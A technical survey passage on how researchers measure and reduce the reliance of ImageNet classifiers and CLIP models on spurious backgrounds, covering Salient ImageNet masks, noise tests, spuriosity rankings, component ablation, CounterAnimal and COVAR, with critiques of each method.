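ImageNet has no outlines of its backgrounds, so the tester first has to find the regions worth disturbing. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, located them using the features of a ResNet50 trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels. For each label *i* and deep feature *j*, they computed

importance(*i*, *j*) = r̄ⱼ(*i*) × wᵢⱼ,

where r̄ⱼ(*i*) is the feature's average value over the training images that the network labels *i*, and wᵢⱼ is the label's weight on that feature. These products add up to the label's average score, apart from a constant, so a high value means that the feature usually contributes a lot. They kept the five highest for each label. Singla's earlier method looked for features associated with errors, so it could miss a spurious feature that helps a network get every image right.

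For each feature, five workers on Mechanical Turk then decided whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer counted. They saw the five images in which the feature was strongest, a heat map for each, and a copy of each image that an algorithm had altered to increase the feature. The altered copies help when a heat map covers two things. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. Of 1,160 features for 232 labels, the workers judged 160 to be spurious, including all five features for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

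To cover more images without more outlining, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of each label in which a feature was strongest, and used the feature's heat map on each image as a soft mask with values between 0 and 1. Other workers compared the heat maps for the five images where the feature was strongest with those for the five where it was weakest, out of the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the maps highlighted the same thing in both groups.

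*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended this to all 1,000 labels. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 features to be spurious, and 357 labels had at least one. A check on the top 260 images per feature confirmed 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the background masks are less reliable. The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* has 6,405,835 masks, five for every ImageNet training image, but workers did not check most of them.

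### Adding noise to the background

Singla and Feizi disturbed an image **x** inside a mask **m** by computing

noisy image = **x** + σ(**z** ⊙ **m**),

where **z** holds a random draw from the standard normal distribution for every pixel value, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and σ sets the strength. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.05 where it is 0.2. They chose this level because the picture's content stays recognisable, so they would expect the prediction to stay the same.

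When Singla and colleagues used noise to disturb one background feature in the 65 images of "loggerhead", a sea turtle, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1% (from 63 correct images to 15). The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 fell from 84.6% to 30.8% (from 55 to 20). The table gives accuracy before and after the noise for this and four other labels. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer much like the one in CLIP, but trained on labels.

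| Label | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B7 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead | 96.9% → 23.1% | 89.2% → 53.8% | 84.6% → 30.8% | 76.9% → 46.2% |
| Three-toed sloth | 96.9% → 32.3% | 93.8% → 69.2% | 67.7% → 0% | 87.7% → 83.1% |
| Mountain tent | 96.9% → 49.2% | 95.4% → 84.6% | 87.7% → 12.3% | 96.9% → 76.9% |
| Speedboat | 98.5% → 41.5% | 98.5% → 87.7% | 38.5% → 13.8% | 100% → 86.2% |
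| Police van | 89.2% → 44.6% | 87.7% → 70.8% | 72.3% → 69.2% | 78.5% → 64.6% |

These labels come from a published selection of examples, and the usual effect is much smaller. Across 985 labels, adding noise everywhere outside the object lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 7.8 points. The photographs also come from ImageNet's training set, so every network in the table except CLIP had probably trained on them. This raises those networks' baseline accuracy.

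The label "drake" appears to be an extreme case. ResNet50 classified 95.4% of the images correctly. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when Singla and Feizi added noise to any one of the spurious features, such as water, but by at most 4.6 points when they added noise to any one of the core features, such as the bird's head. They conclude that the network relies mostly on spurious features for this label. That may be right, but testing one feature at a time understates the importance of features that can replace each other. If the head, the bill and the plumage are each enough to identify the bird, adding noise to only one of them won't lower accuracy, even if the network relies entirely on the bird.

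Object size matters too. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides object outlines for 15 ImageNet classes with very strong spurious cues. Models relied on spurious features far more for these classes than for ten everyday comparison classes. The objects in the 15 classes were also smaller and less centred, and Moayeri and colleagues think this is one reason for the greater reliance.

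A mask, like a heat map, can isolate grass or water but not night or fog. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues that don't occupy a particular region of the image. The noise test could therefore examine the uncommon locations in FOCUS, but not the uncommon times or weather.

### The effect of the noise itself

The argument for the test is that adding noise to a region should have no effect if the network does not use what the region contains. This is true only if the network would ignore the region whatever was in it. ResNet50's deep features are averages over the whole image, so speckle in a corner can activate a feature for rough textures and raise the score of another label, even if the original water contributed nothing. Similarly, Singla and Feizi decided against blacking out regions because pretrained networks were not trained on images with black holes in them.

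Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to the noise test in *Spuriosity Rankings*, although Singla and Feizi are co-authors of the paper. They argue that networks may behave differently on noisy images than on natural ones, and that the results depend too much on the strength of the noise. They add that some networks, especially vision transformers, are trained with noise, so their drops are not comparable with those of other networks.

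A mask for water usually covers more pixels than a mask for a bird's head, so it adds more noise. To control for this, Singla and Feizi repeated their comparison with the average size of the disturbance about equal for spurious and core features, and found similar trends.

Another test is to add noise to the object and its surroundings separately in the same photographs. Singla and Feizi had found that four networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions, but they had used different images for the two measurements. Singla and colleagues used the same images for both, enlarged the core masks to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside them as surroundings. ResNet50 then lost 7.8 points from noise in the surroundings and 34.6 points from noise on the object. This better comparison contradicts the earlier conclusion that networks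 hardly distinguish the two.

To compare networks, Singla and colleagues use relative core sensitivity:

RCS = (C − S) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a)),

where C is accuracy with noise in the surroundings, S is accuracy with noise on the object, and *a* is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average. For ResNet50, C is 84.5% and S is 57.6%, which gives an RCS of 0.46. DeiT-B, a vision transformer, scores 94.6% and 91.6%. The difference is only 3 points, but at most 13.8 points were possible, so its RCS is 0.22. On average, transformers had an RCS of 0.23 and convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet50, had 0.41.

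Singla and colleagues interpret this as transformers relying more on spurious features, but the result depends partly on the formula. Dividing the accuracy lost to noise in the surroundings by the accuracy lost to noise on the object gives 0.22 for ResNet50, 0.27 for DeiT-B and 0.44 for CLIP ViT-B/32. By this measure DeiT-B hardly differs from ResNet50, while CLIP still looks much more dependent on the surroundings. DeiT-B lost only 4.1 points when the noise covered the object, so noise at this strength barely tests it.

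Noise in the surroundings sometimes improves accuracy. It raised EfficientNet-B4's accuracy from 87.2% to 91.2%, perhaps because it hid misleading objects or because of how that network was trained.

Milder changes avoid some of these problems. Wang and colleagues turned a region grey to remove its colour, blurred it to remove its texture, or cut it into patches and rotated each one to break up its shapes. Rotating patches of the books in a bookcase made a network answer "tobacco shop". Across all 5,000 features, the accuracy losses of ResNet50 and a small DeiT had a correlation of 0.72. Agreement between such different networks makes it less likely that the losses come from one network's particular reaction to strange pixels. For a single background feature, the tester could also add the same amount of noise to a part of the background outside the feature, and count only the additional loss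 from noise on the feature as evidence that the network uses it.

### Training on noisy backgrounds

Singla and colleagues also used the masks for training, in a method they call core risk minimisation. Instead of the average loss on the original images, it minimises the average loss on images with noise outside the core mask **c**:

minimise the average of loss(*f*(**x** + **z** ⊙ (1 − **c**)), *y*),

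where *f* is the network, *y* is the correct label and **z** is noise of a chosen strength. If an image has no mask, **c** is set to 1 everywhere, which brings back standard training.

Networks overfitted to the noise when every batch of images contained it, so the researchers left it out of randomly chosen batches. They also tried a penalty on the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the mask:

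penalty = ‖(1 − **c**) ⊙ ∇ₓ loss‖²,

where ∇ₓ loss records how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The table gives averages over four training runs of a ResNet50.

| Training | Original images | Noise in surroundings | Noise on object | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the mask | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
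| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

Combining the two raised accuracy with noisy surroundings by 11.8 points without lowering accuracy on the original images. Accuracy with noise on the object fell, so the network did not simply become more tolerant of noise everywhere. But the training and the test both put the same kind of noise around the object, and a network can learn to ignore that noise without learning to ignore grass. These results don't include photographs of objects in uncommon settings, which would test whether the gain carries over.

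### Sorting photographs by how strongly the cue appears

Wang and colleagues avoid altered images by sorting the ones they already have. They define the spuriosity of an image *x* for a class *c* as

spuriosity = (1/|S(*c*)|) × Σ (rⱼ(*x*) − μⱼ) / sⱼ,

where S(*c*) is the set of features that people judged spurious for the class, rⱼ(*x*) is the strength of feature *j* in the image, and μⱼ and sⱼ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Suppose that the only spurious feature for otters responds to water, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. An otter photograph where the feature is 1.8 gets a spuriosity of 2, and one where it is 0.4 gets −1.5. Otters in water therefore end up at the top of the ranking and otters on land at the bottom.

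The spurious gap is accuracy on the highest-ranked images minus accuracy on the lowest-ranked ones. For each of the 357 classes with a spurious feature, Wang and colleagues used the top ten and bottom ten of the 50 validation images. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, where the cues were weak.

With ten images at each end and accuracy of about 80%, the estimated gap for one model and one class has a 95% confidence interval of about ±35 points. Averaging over 357 classes reduces this to about ±2 points, so the overall gaps are far too large to be chance. But the photographs were not matched for anything else. An otter on land may also be further away or half hidden by grass, so controls for object size and pose are needed here as much as in FOCUS.

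The gaps for individual classes correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of models. (One appendix writes this as *r*², but the published matrix gives *r*, so one model's gaps typically account for a little under half of the variance in another's.) Wang and colleagues infer that the training data matter far more than the training method, since models that learn from the same images acquire the same biases. The gap also varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models, which supports the same conclusion.

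Both figures probably overstate the case, because every model faced the same 20 photographs per class. If three of the ten lowest-ranked otter photographs were blurred or mislabelled, nearly every model would show a large gap for otters, whether or not it used water. Splitting each class's images at random and computing the same correlation would show how much of the 0.69 comes from shared hard images.

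The ranking and the noise test agree about networks trained to resist malicious changes to pixels. Their RCS was lower than that of ordinary ResNets, and in the ranking they had the lowest effective robustness, meaning accuracy relative to the general trend. The two tests disagree about CLIP. Its transformer versions had the lowest RCS of all, but in the ranking CLIP had the highest effective robustness when it classified by label names. (The introduction to *Spuriosity Rankings* states the reverse, but the detailed results don't support it.)

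One explanation is that the two tests measure different things. The ranking uses cues associated with ImageNet labels, which CLIP did not learn from, so CLIP may depend heavily on the surroundings in general without depending on these particular cues. CLIP's effective robustness dropped considerably after researchers trained a new output layer for it on ImageNet, which fits this explanation.

### Cues that favour another label

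In 15.7% of the classes, models did better when the spurious cue was weak. For "car wheel", they were on average 54.2 points less accurate on the highest-ranked photographs than on the lowest-ranked ones. The spurious cue for a car wheel is the body of a car, which is also a core feature of ImageNet's car labels, so models choose one of those labels instead when a photograph shows much of the car. In all, 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of some other class.

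Many of these errors are arguably correct answers. According to a corrected set of labels, 14% of all validation images show objects from several classes, compared with 80% of the highest-ranked images in the five classes with the most negative gaps and only 8% of the lowest-ranked ones. A model that answers "car" for a photograph of a whole car has used a cue outside the wheel, but its answer is right.

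Singla and colleagues found a similar mixture without using noise. For each class, they compared the images that their adversarially robust ResNet50 wrongly assigned to it with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features. For example, the network labelled a fireboat an "airship", apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the reverse held, so the spurious features helped the network tell true members of the class from false ones. They also show an image in which the network recognised a matchstick from its flame, although most of the matchstick was outside the picture.

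Noise and ranking both test whether the classifier keeps a label when its cue is weak. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, instead look for images that contain only the spurious feature and still receive the label. If a picture of empty water is labelled "loggerhead", for example, the water alone is enough to produce the label, and a turtle's unusual pose or hidden flipper can't explain the error. But a classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 labels even when none fits, so every empty scene will get some label. The error is more worrying if the network assigns the label with high confidence, or if the picture contains something else it could have named. Since the images come from a deliberate search, they can show that the failure exists but not how often it happens.

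### Removing components with a sparse autoencoder

Changing the network leaves the photograph alone, so neither noise nor differences between photographs can explain the result. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. For every patch of the image, it rewrites the layer's list of numbers **x** as

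**x** = f₁**n**₁ + f₂**n**₂ + … + **b** + **ε**,

where **n**ⱼ is the direction of component *j*, fⱼ is its activation, **b** is a constant and **ε** is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. To remove component *k*, the tester subtracts fₖ**n**ₖ and runs the remaining layers on the result. It is best to keep **ε**. Otherwise the autoencoder's own errors also change the output, and the tester may mistake their effect for the effect of the component.

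Joseph and colleagues found components in CLIP that respond to the land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto matching and mismatched scenes. They report that suppressing selected components improved CLIP's performance on this task, with the best results in the middle layers. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this improvement is evidence that CLIP was using the components.

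However, Waterbirds is a poor dataset for measuring what a model loses when a background feature is removed. It has only two labels, so a model that could no longer recognise a lake or a boat might score just as well. Even within the task, a gain in one group can hide a loss in another. As a hypothetical example, suppose removing water raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 80% and lowers accuracy on waterbirds on water from 92% to 84%. With 642 test images in each group, the model gains about 128 correct answers and loses about 51, but worst-group accuracy would reflect only the gain.

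Removing one component can also weaken others, because an autoencoder has many more components than the layer has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. If the directions for water and for ducks have a cosine of 0.3, and the water component has an activation of 10, then subtracting it lowers the reading along the duck direction by 3. A model that recognises ducks less well after the removal may therefore have lost part of its representation of the duck rather than a background it relied on.

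Components vary a lot in how widely they affect the output. Joseph and colleagues turned up one component at a time and measured how the probability of each word changed in a vocabulary of thousands. Their score is the sum of the squared changes, which equals 1/*n* if the component spreads all the probability evenly over *n* words. In one of the last layers, 1,322 of 12,000 components scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. Others had little effect, or spread probability over hundreds or thousands of words. A component that affects hundreds of words is risky to remove, although this test turned components up far beyond their normal range rather than removing them.

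The tester should therefore measure accuracy on unrelated labels before and after the removal, and repeat the test with randomly chosen components that are about as active as the ones removed. If removing them changes the Waterbirds score just as much, the effect isn't specific to backgrounds.

### Removing singular vectors

If removing the "water" component changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the autoencoder may have divided water among several components. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) cites evidence that a component that seems to represent one concept can fail to activate when a more specific component takes its place. Removing "water" might then leave "lake" untouched. The paper also notes that autoencoders trained on similar data can produce entirely different sets of components.

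Their own method works on CLIP's weights and needs no images. In a vision transformer, units called attention heads move information between patches. One matrix in each head, W, determines what information it moves. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into a sum:

W = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

In each term, the head reads the direction **u** from one patch and writes the direction **v** to another, with strength σ. Setting one σ to zero stops the head from passing on that information. Gentile and colleagues studied the 4,096 terms in the last four layers of a larger CLIP model, where each layer has 16 heads and each head has 64 terms. They used an algorithm to describe each direction as a weighted combination of a few phrases.

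They report that suppressing selected terms makes CLIP less sensitive to spurious correlations, without retraining. The directions within a head are at right angles to each other, so removing one leaves the head's other terms unchanged. This avoids the overlap between autoencoder components, but only inside that head. Another head may write the same background information, which would then still reach the output.

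A single direction can also combine things that a tester would want to keep separate. The phrases for one direction include "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Removing that direction to stop CLIP from relying on snow could also make CLIP worse at recognising winter coats.

### Changing the weights of a single label

Deleting a background feature from the whole network will hurt performance on any label for which the feature is core. One feature in ImageNet appears to respond to mountains. It is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for labels such as "valley" and "volcano". Without it, the network might stop confusing marmots with their surroundings, but it would also lose much of the information it uses to recognize volcanoes.

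The output layer allows a narrower change, because each label has its own weights there. Setting the weight of "marmot" on the mountain feature to zero doesn't change the score for "volcano", but it can change which of the two labels scores higher.

Wang and colleagues used training to find such changes. They took five networks and retrained only the output layer, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. The spurious gap fell by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and accuracy on ordinary validation images fell by 1 to 3 points. The small final gap is partly a result of stopping training as soon as the gap was below 5 points, so the loss in ordinary accuracy is more informative. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. Retraining on images that the network had misclassified narrowed it only slightly and reduced accuracy more, perhaps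 because many of those images have wrong labels.

The deep features stayed the same, so they must already have contained enough information to recognise most of the objects without the usual cues. For these networks, much of the gap came from how the output layer weighted the background rather than from a failure to represent the object.

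## Testing CLIP and multimodal models

Failures in uncommon settings are harder to measure in CLIP and in chat models that accept pictures than in classifiers trained on ImageNet. Anyone can download ImageNet's training images and check how often a setting appears, such as ships on grass. CLIP and the chat models learned from far larger collections of captioned web images, and testers have to guess which settings were rare in them. The test photographs may also be among the training images, and the score depends on the words the tester gives the model.

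### Unknown training images and a free choice of words

CLIP has one network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a sentence. To classify a photograph, the tester writes a sentence for each allowed label, such as "A photo of otter.", and picks the label whose sentence has the list with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. CLIP has no output layer with fixed labels, so the tester chooses both the wording of the sentence, called the prompt, and the list of labels. Either choice can change the accuracy gap.

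If a model's training set includes some of the test images, the measured accuracy gap between common and uncommon settings can be too small or too large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model correctly classifies 80% of new photographs in common settings and 60% in uncommon ones, but 95% of the photographs it trained on in either setting. If a fifth of the test images in each group were in its training set, the measured accuracies would be 83% and 67%, and the gap would be 16 points instead of 20. If the training set included a fifth of the common-setting images but none of the others, the measured gap would be 23 points.

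Some researchers have trained their own versions of CLIP on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images that a tester can search for copies of test images. Nobody outside OpenAI can search the original CLIP's training images. It is safer to test with photographs taken after the training images were collected.

### How CounterAnimal was built

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that most robustness tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models, which makes CLIP look more robust than it is. They add that earlier research found such test sets in CLIP's training data. They built the CounterAnimal dataset to target CLIP's weaknesses.

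They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife photographs, for animals that are ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They discarded photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels or several kinds of animal, and those where the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They then labelled the backgrounds with categories such as water, snow, grass and sky.

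The researchers chose the backgrounds for the test by running one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION images, with ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the allowed labels. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the "hard" group. The finished set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

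This model's accuracy on polar bears falls from 97.6% on snow to 70.9% on grass, and its accuracy on vultures falls from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

The 5-point threshold is low because an average animal has only about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. If the background had no effect and accuracy was 50%, two groups of that size would differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes a chance difference even more likely. Chance cannot explain an average drop of 30 points over 45 animals, but it can exaggerate the drop for any one of them.

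The drop in accuracy for polar bears depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture recognised 100% of them on snow and 93.6% on grass, a drop of 6.4 points instead of 26.7. (The published table lists this drop as 16.36, but the accuracies in it give 6.37.) For two animals, the king snake and the hyena, OpenAI's model did slightly better on the hard photographs.

### Model size, data quantity and data quality

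The table shows some of Wang and colleagues' results, averaged over the 45 animals with equal weight. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are training sets that their makers filtered strictly for quality. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the drop in log-odds, the scale used for effective robustness.

| Model | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
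| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points | 1.25 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points | 0.98 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 points | 1.04 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 0.88 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 points | 0.90 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 0.86 |
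| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 0.74 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 points | 0.86 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 0.75 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points | 0.63 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data reduce reliance on backgrounds, but more data of the same quality does not necessarily help. They report the same pattern for effective robustness.

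The benefit from model size appears smaller in log-odds than in accuracy points. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the accuracy drop is 9.4 points smaller for ViT-bigG/14 than for the much smaller ViT-B/16. If both models had the smaller one's drop in log-odds, the larger model's accuracy would still drop by only about 13 points, so its higher general accuracy accounts for roughly three-quarters of the improvement. The results for data quality are mixed. Training on DataComp-1B reduces the drop in both accuracy points and log-odds, but the ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B has the same drop in log-odds as the one trained on LAION-2B.

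The prompt and the scoring rule matter about as much as these differences between models. When Wang and colleagues averaged the text network's output over 80 different sentences, the accuracy drop for the model used for selection shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. Shortening the list of labels from 1,000 to the 20 most easily confused names hardly changed the drop (31.0 points). Counting an answer as correct if the right name was among the top five of 1,000 cut it to 16.1 points. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the top-five rule cut the drop from 15.1 points to 2.9, so on most of the hard photographs it got wrong, the correct name was near the top of its list.

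### The comparison with ImageNet models

ImageNet models are reportedly more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points, compared with 16.5 for OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture and 20.0 for the LAION-2B version. The comparison may be unfair to CLIP, because the backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model and no ImageNet models.

The selection clearly inflated the drop of the model used for it, the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. Its drop is 6.0 points larger than that of the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. For ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, the same change of training data makes a difference of only 0.9 and 1.6 points. About 4 to 5 points of the selection model's 30.2-point drop therefore seem to come from its use in the selection. With the 80 sentences, the same calculation gives only about 1 point. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that their procedure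 overfitted the prompt more than the particular model.

That correction is too small to explain the difference between CLIP and ImageNet models, but the selection could still favour backgrounds that mislead CLIP models in general. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the selection with an ImageNet ResNet50. They call the result CounterAnimal-I.

| Model | Drop when CLIP chose the backgrounds | Drop when ResNet50 chose them |
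|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 23.5 points | 19.8 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 points | 14.1 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 points | 15.8 points |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 15.5 points | 22.9 points |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 points | 18.4 points |

The drop grew by 5 to 12 points for all 15 ImageNet models, and the ranking shifted in CLIP's favour. The claim that ImageNet models are more robust therefore holds only for the backgrounds in CounterAnimal. Wang and colleagues reply that they intended this. Models trained on different images learn different spurious features, so a test for CLIP has to be built with CLIP. By the same reasoning, CLIP's advantage on test sets built around ImageNet models' errors is weak evidence of its general robustness.

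Most CLIP models lost about the same amount of accuracy on both sets, so selecting with CLIP does not fully explain their drops. The similar drops also suggest that the two sets have much in common, perhaps including photographs that are hard for any model. Of the nine animals for which Wang and colleagues list both pairs of backgrounds, eight have the same easy background in both sets. The two models differed mainly in which background was hardest.

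Counting training images would avoid the problem of selecting with a model. Wang and colleagues tried this with a search tool for LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection, by counting the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each animal's name. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. This is fair evidence that CLIP does worse on backgrounds that are rare in its training data. However, some of the counts are tiny, and if the search tool uses a CLIP model to rank its matches, it will tend to return animals on the backgrounds where CLIP does better.

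They also tested whether training with captions keeps a model from relying on background colour, and in this experiment it did not. They made images of nine kinds of object, with each kind on its own background colour 80% of the time, and trained CLIP further on them. A ResNet50 version then got 95.7% right on images with the same colour pattern and 0.8% when the colours changed. With ordinary labels instead of captions, the figures were 94.4% and 5.3%. Captions that named the background colour did not help (94.1% and 0.2%). Before this extra training, CLIP had scored 69.7% and 68.3%, so it had hardly used the colours and learned to rely on them from the new images.

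### How much of the drop comes from the background

Rubinstein and colleagues tested CounterAnimal with the backgrounds removed. They outlined each animal automatically, replaced everything else with grey and cropped the picture to the animal. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, this reduced the difference between easy and hard photographs from 15.0 points to 8.5. The difference should have disappeared if the background caused all of it, so they conclude that the hard photographs are about 8 to 10 points harder for other reasons.

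The 8.5 comes from using the true label to choose the outline, but this hardly matters here, because choosing the outline on which a group of models was most confident gave 8.8. A second experiment used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input but still receives the whole photograph. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that the background is unimportant, because AlphaCLIP can still use it.

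Some of the remaining 8.5 points may still depend on the setting, because the setting affects the bird's pose. The easy flamingos stand in water, and the hard ones appear against the sky, where they are probably flying. Replacing the sky with grey doesn't change the pose, and a model that rarely saw flying flamingos in training may fail on them whatever the background.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, make a similar objection from inside the model. They divide the patches of an image into groups with similar content, using CLIP's own features. They then stop CLIP from reading one group at a time and record how far the match with the predicted label falls:

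importance(k) = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ),

where s is the original match and sₖ is the match without group k. If the important groups mostly overlap with the background, they count the error as driven by the background.

A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. By this measure, only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors were due to the background, which is about 2.0% of all the easy photographs and 3.4% of all the hard ones. Background errors would account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-percentage-point gap in error rate between the two groups. Most of the errors in CounterAnimal were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

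This probably understates the effect of the background, because an error can belong to both categories. The spotted coat may give "jaguar" and "cheetah" similar scores, and the grass may then raise "cheetah" above "jaguar". In the cow-or-camel calculation, too, the background decides the label when the animal's shape is ambiguous. A map for the predicted label would still highlight the cat, since its coat contributes most of the match with "cheetah", so Agarwal and colleagues would attribute the error to the animal.

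The two estimates are consistent. Cropping out the background closes 6.5 points of the 15-point gap, while the maps attribute only 1.4 of 14.5 points to the background. This could be because the background can change a close decision, and cropping prevents that. Cropping also enlarges the animal, so 6.5 points may overestimate the effect of the background alone.

### Controlled variants in COVAR

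Agarwal and colleagues built a second test set, COVAR, to separate these causes. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. They then made 11 more versions of each of these 33,000 images by changing the object's size, the viewpoint and other properties, bringing the total to 396,000.

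OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on the images with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The loss was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Because only the images with new backgrounds were edited, the 23.8 points include the effect of any editing faults. Placing each object in another typical setting for its class, as Mixed-Same does in the Backgrounds Challenge, would control for this.

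Comparisons within COVAR are more reliable because all the images have been edited. The table gives results for the same model. Agarwal and colleagues report background-driven errors as a share of all errors, and the last column shows this figure converted to a share of all images.

| Version | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by the background | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
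| Also flipped left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Also from another viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Also at another size | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Changing the object's size more than triples the share of images that CLIP misclassifies because of the background. The cow-or-camel calculation predicts this, since small objects provide less evidence of their own. Agarwal and colleagues treat a change of viewpoint as a separate problem because the share of errors caused by the background hardly changes. But these errors still rise from 7.5% to 12.4% of all images.

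They tested 18 models, including several versions of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The most accurate was a ViT-H trained on a filtered set of 5 billion images, which averaged 56.8% over eight versions of the images. Increasing model size alone did little to reduce reliance on the background. Among the three largest models trained on LAION-2B, the background caused errors on 6.5 to 6.8% of the images with new backgrounds, with no clear trend by size. Smaller patches reduced these errors more. Among models trained on DataComp-1B, the error rate due to background was 10.4% for one that divides the image into patches 32 pixels wide and 6.3% for one with 16-pixel patches. The models with the largest drops in the CounterAnimal table also use 32-pixel patches, although CounterAnimal's selection process favoured that architecture's weaknesses.

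COVAR separates the effects of size, viewpoint and background better than CounterAnimal does, because it changes them one at a time. But CounterAnimal uses photographs of real settings, which COVAR's generated scenes may not reproduce.

### CLIP on Waterbirds

CLIP also makes errors on Waterbirds, although it never trained on that dataset's 95% correlation between birds and backgrounds. Any link it makes between waterbirds and water comes from its web training data. Rubinstein and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for a CLIP ViT-L/14 and 72.9% for a CLIP ResNet50. Sagawa and colleagues used standard training to fit a ResNet50 to Waterbirds, and it scored 60.0%. CLIP's higher scores don't show that it resists correlations in its own training data, because it didn't train on this one.

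The lowest group accuracy can also reflect the label names. A model that matches pictures with words may match the word "landbird" poorly to pictures of landbirds, and so do badly on them against any background. A full report should give all four group accuracies and the wording of the labels, so that readers can compare results for each type of bird on land and on water.

Masking the background raised the ViT-L/14 from 83.6% to 96.0%, but the second figure depends heavily on how the outline is chosen. The procedure picks the outline on which CLIP gives the correct label the highest probability, which inflates accuracy when there are only two labels. If an image had five candidate outlines and CLIP guessed at random on each, at least one would favour the correct label 97% of the time. When Rubinstein and colleagues chose the outline without using the label, worst-group accuracy was 86.8%,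 which is a fairer estimate of what masking achieves in practice. The true effect of the background is probably between those implied by the two results, because the second rule sometimes picks something other than the bird.

### Scoring a chat model

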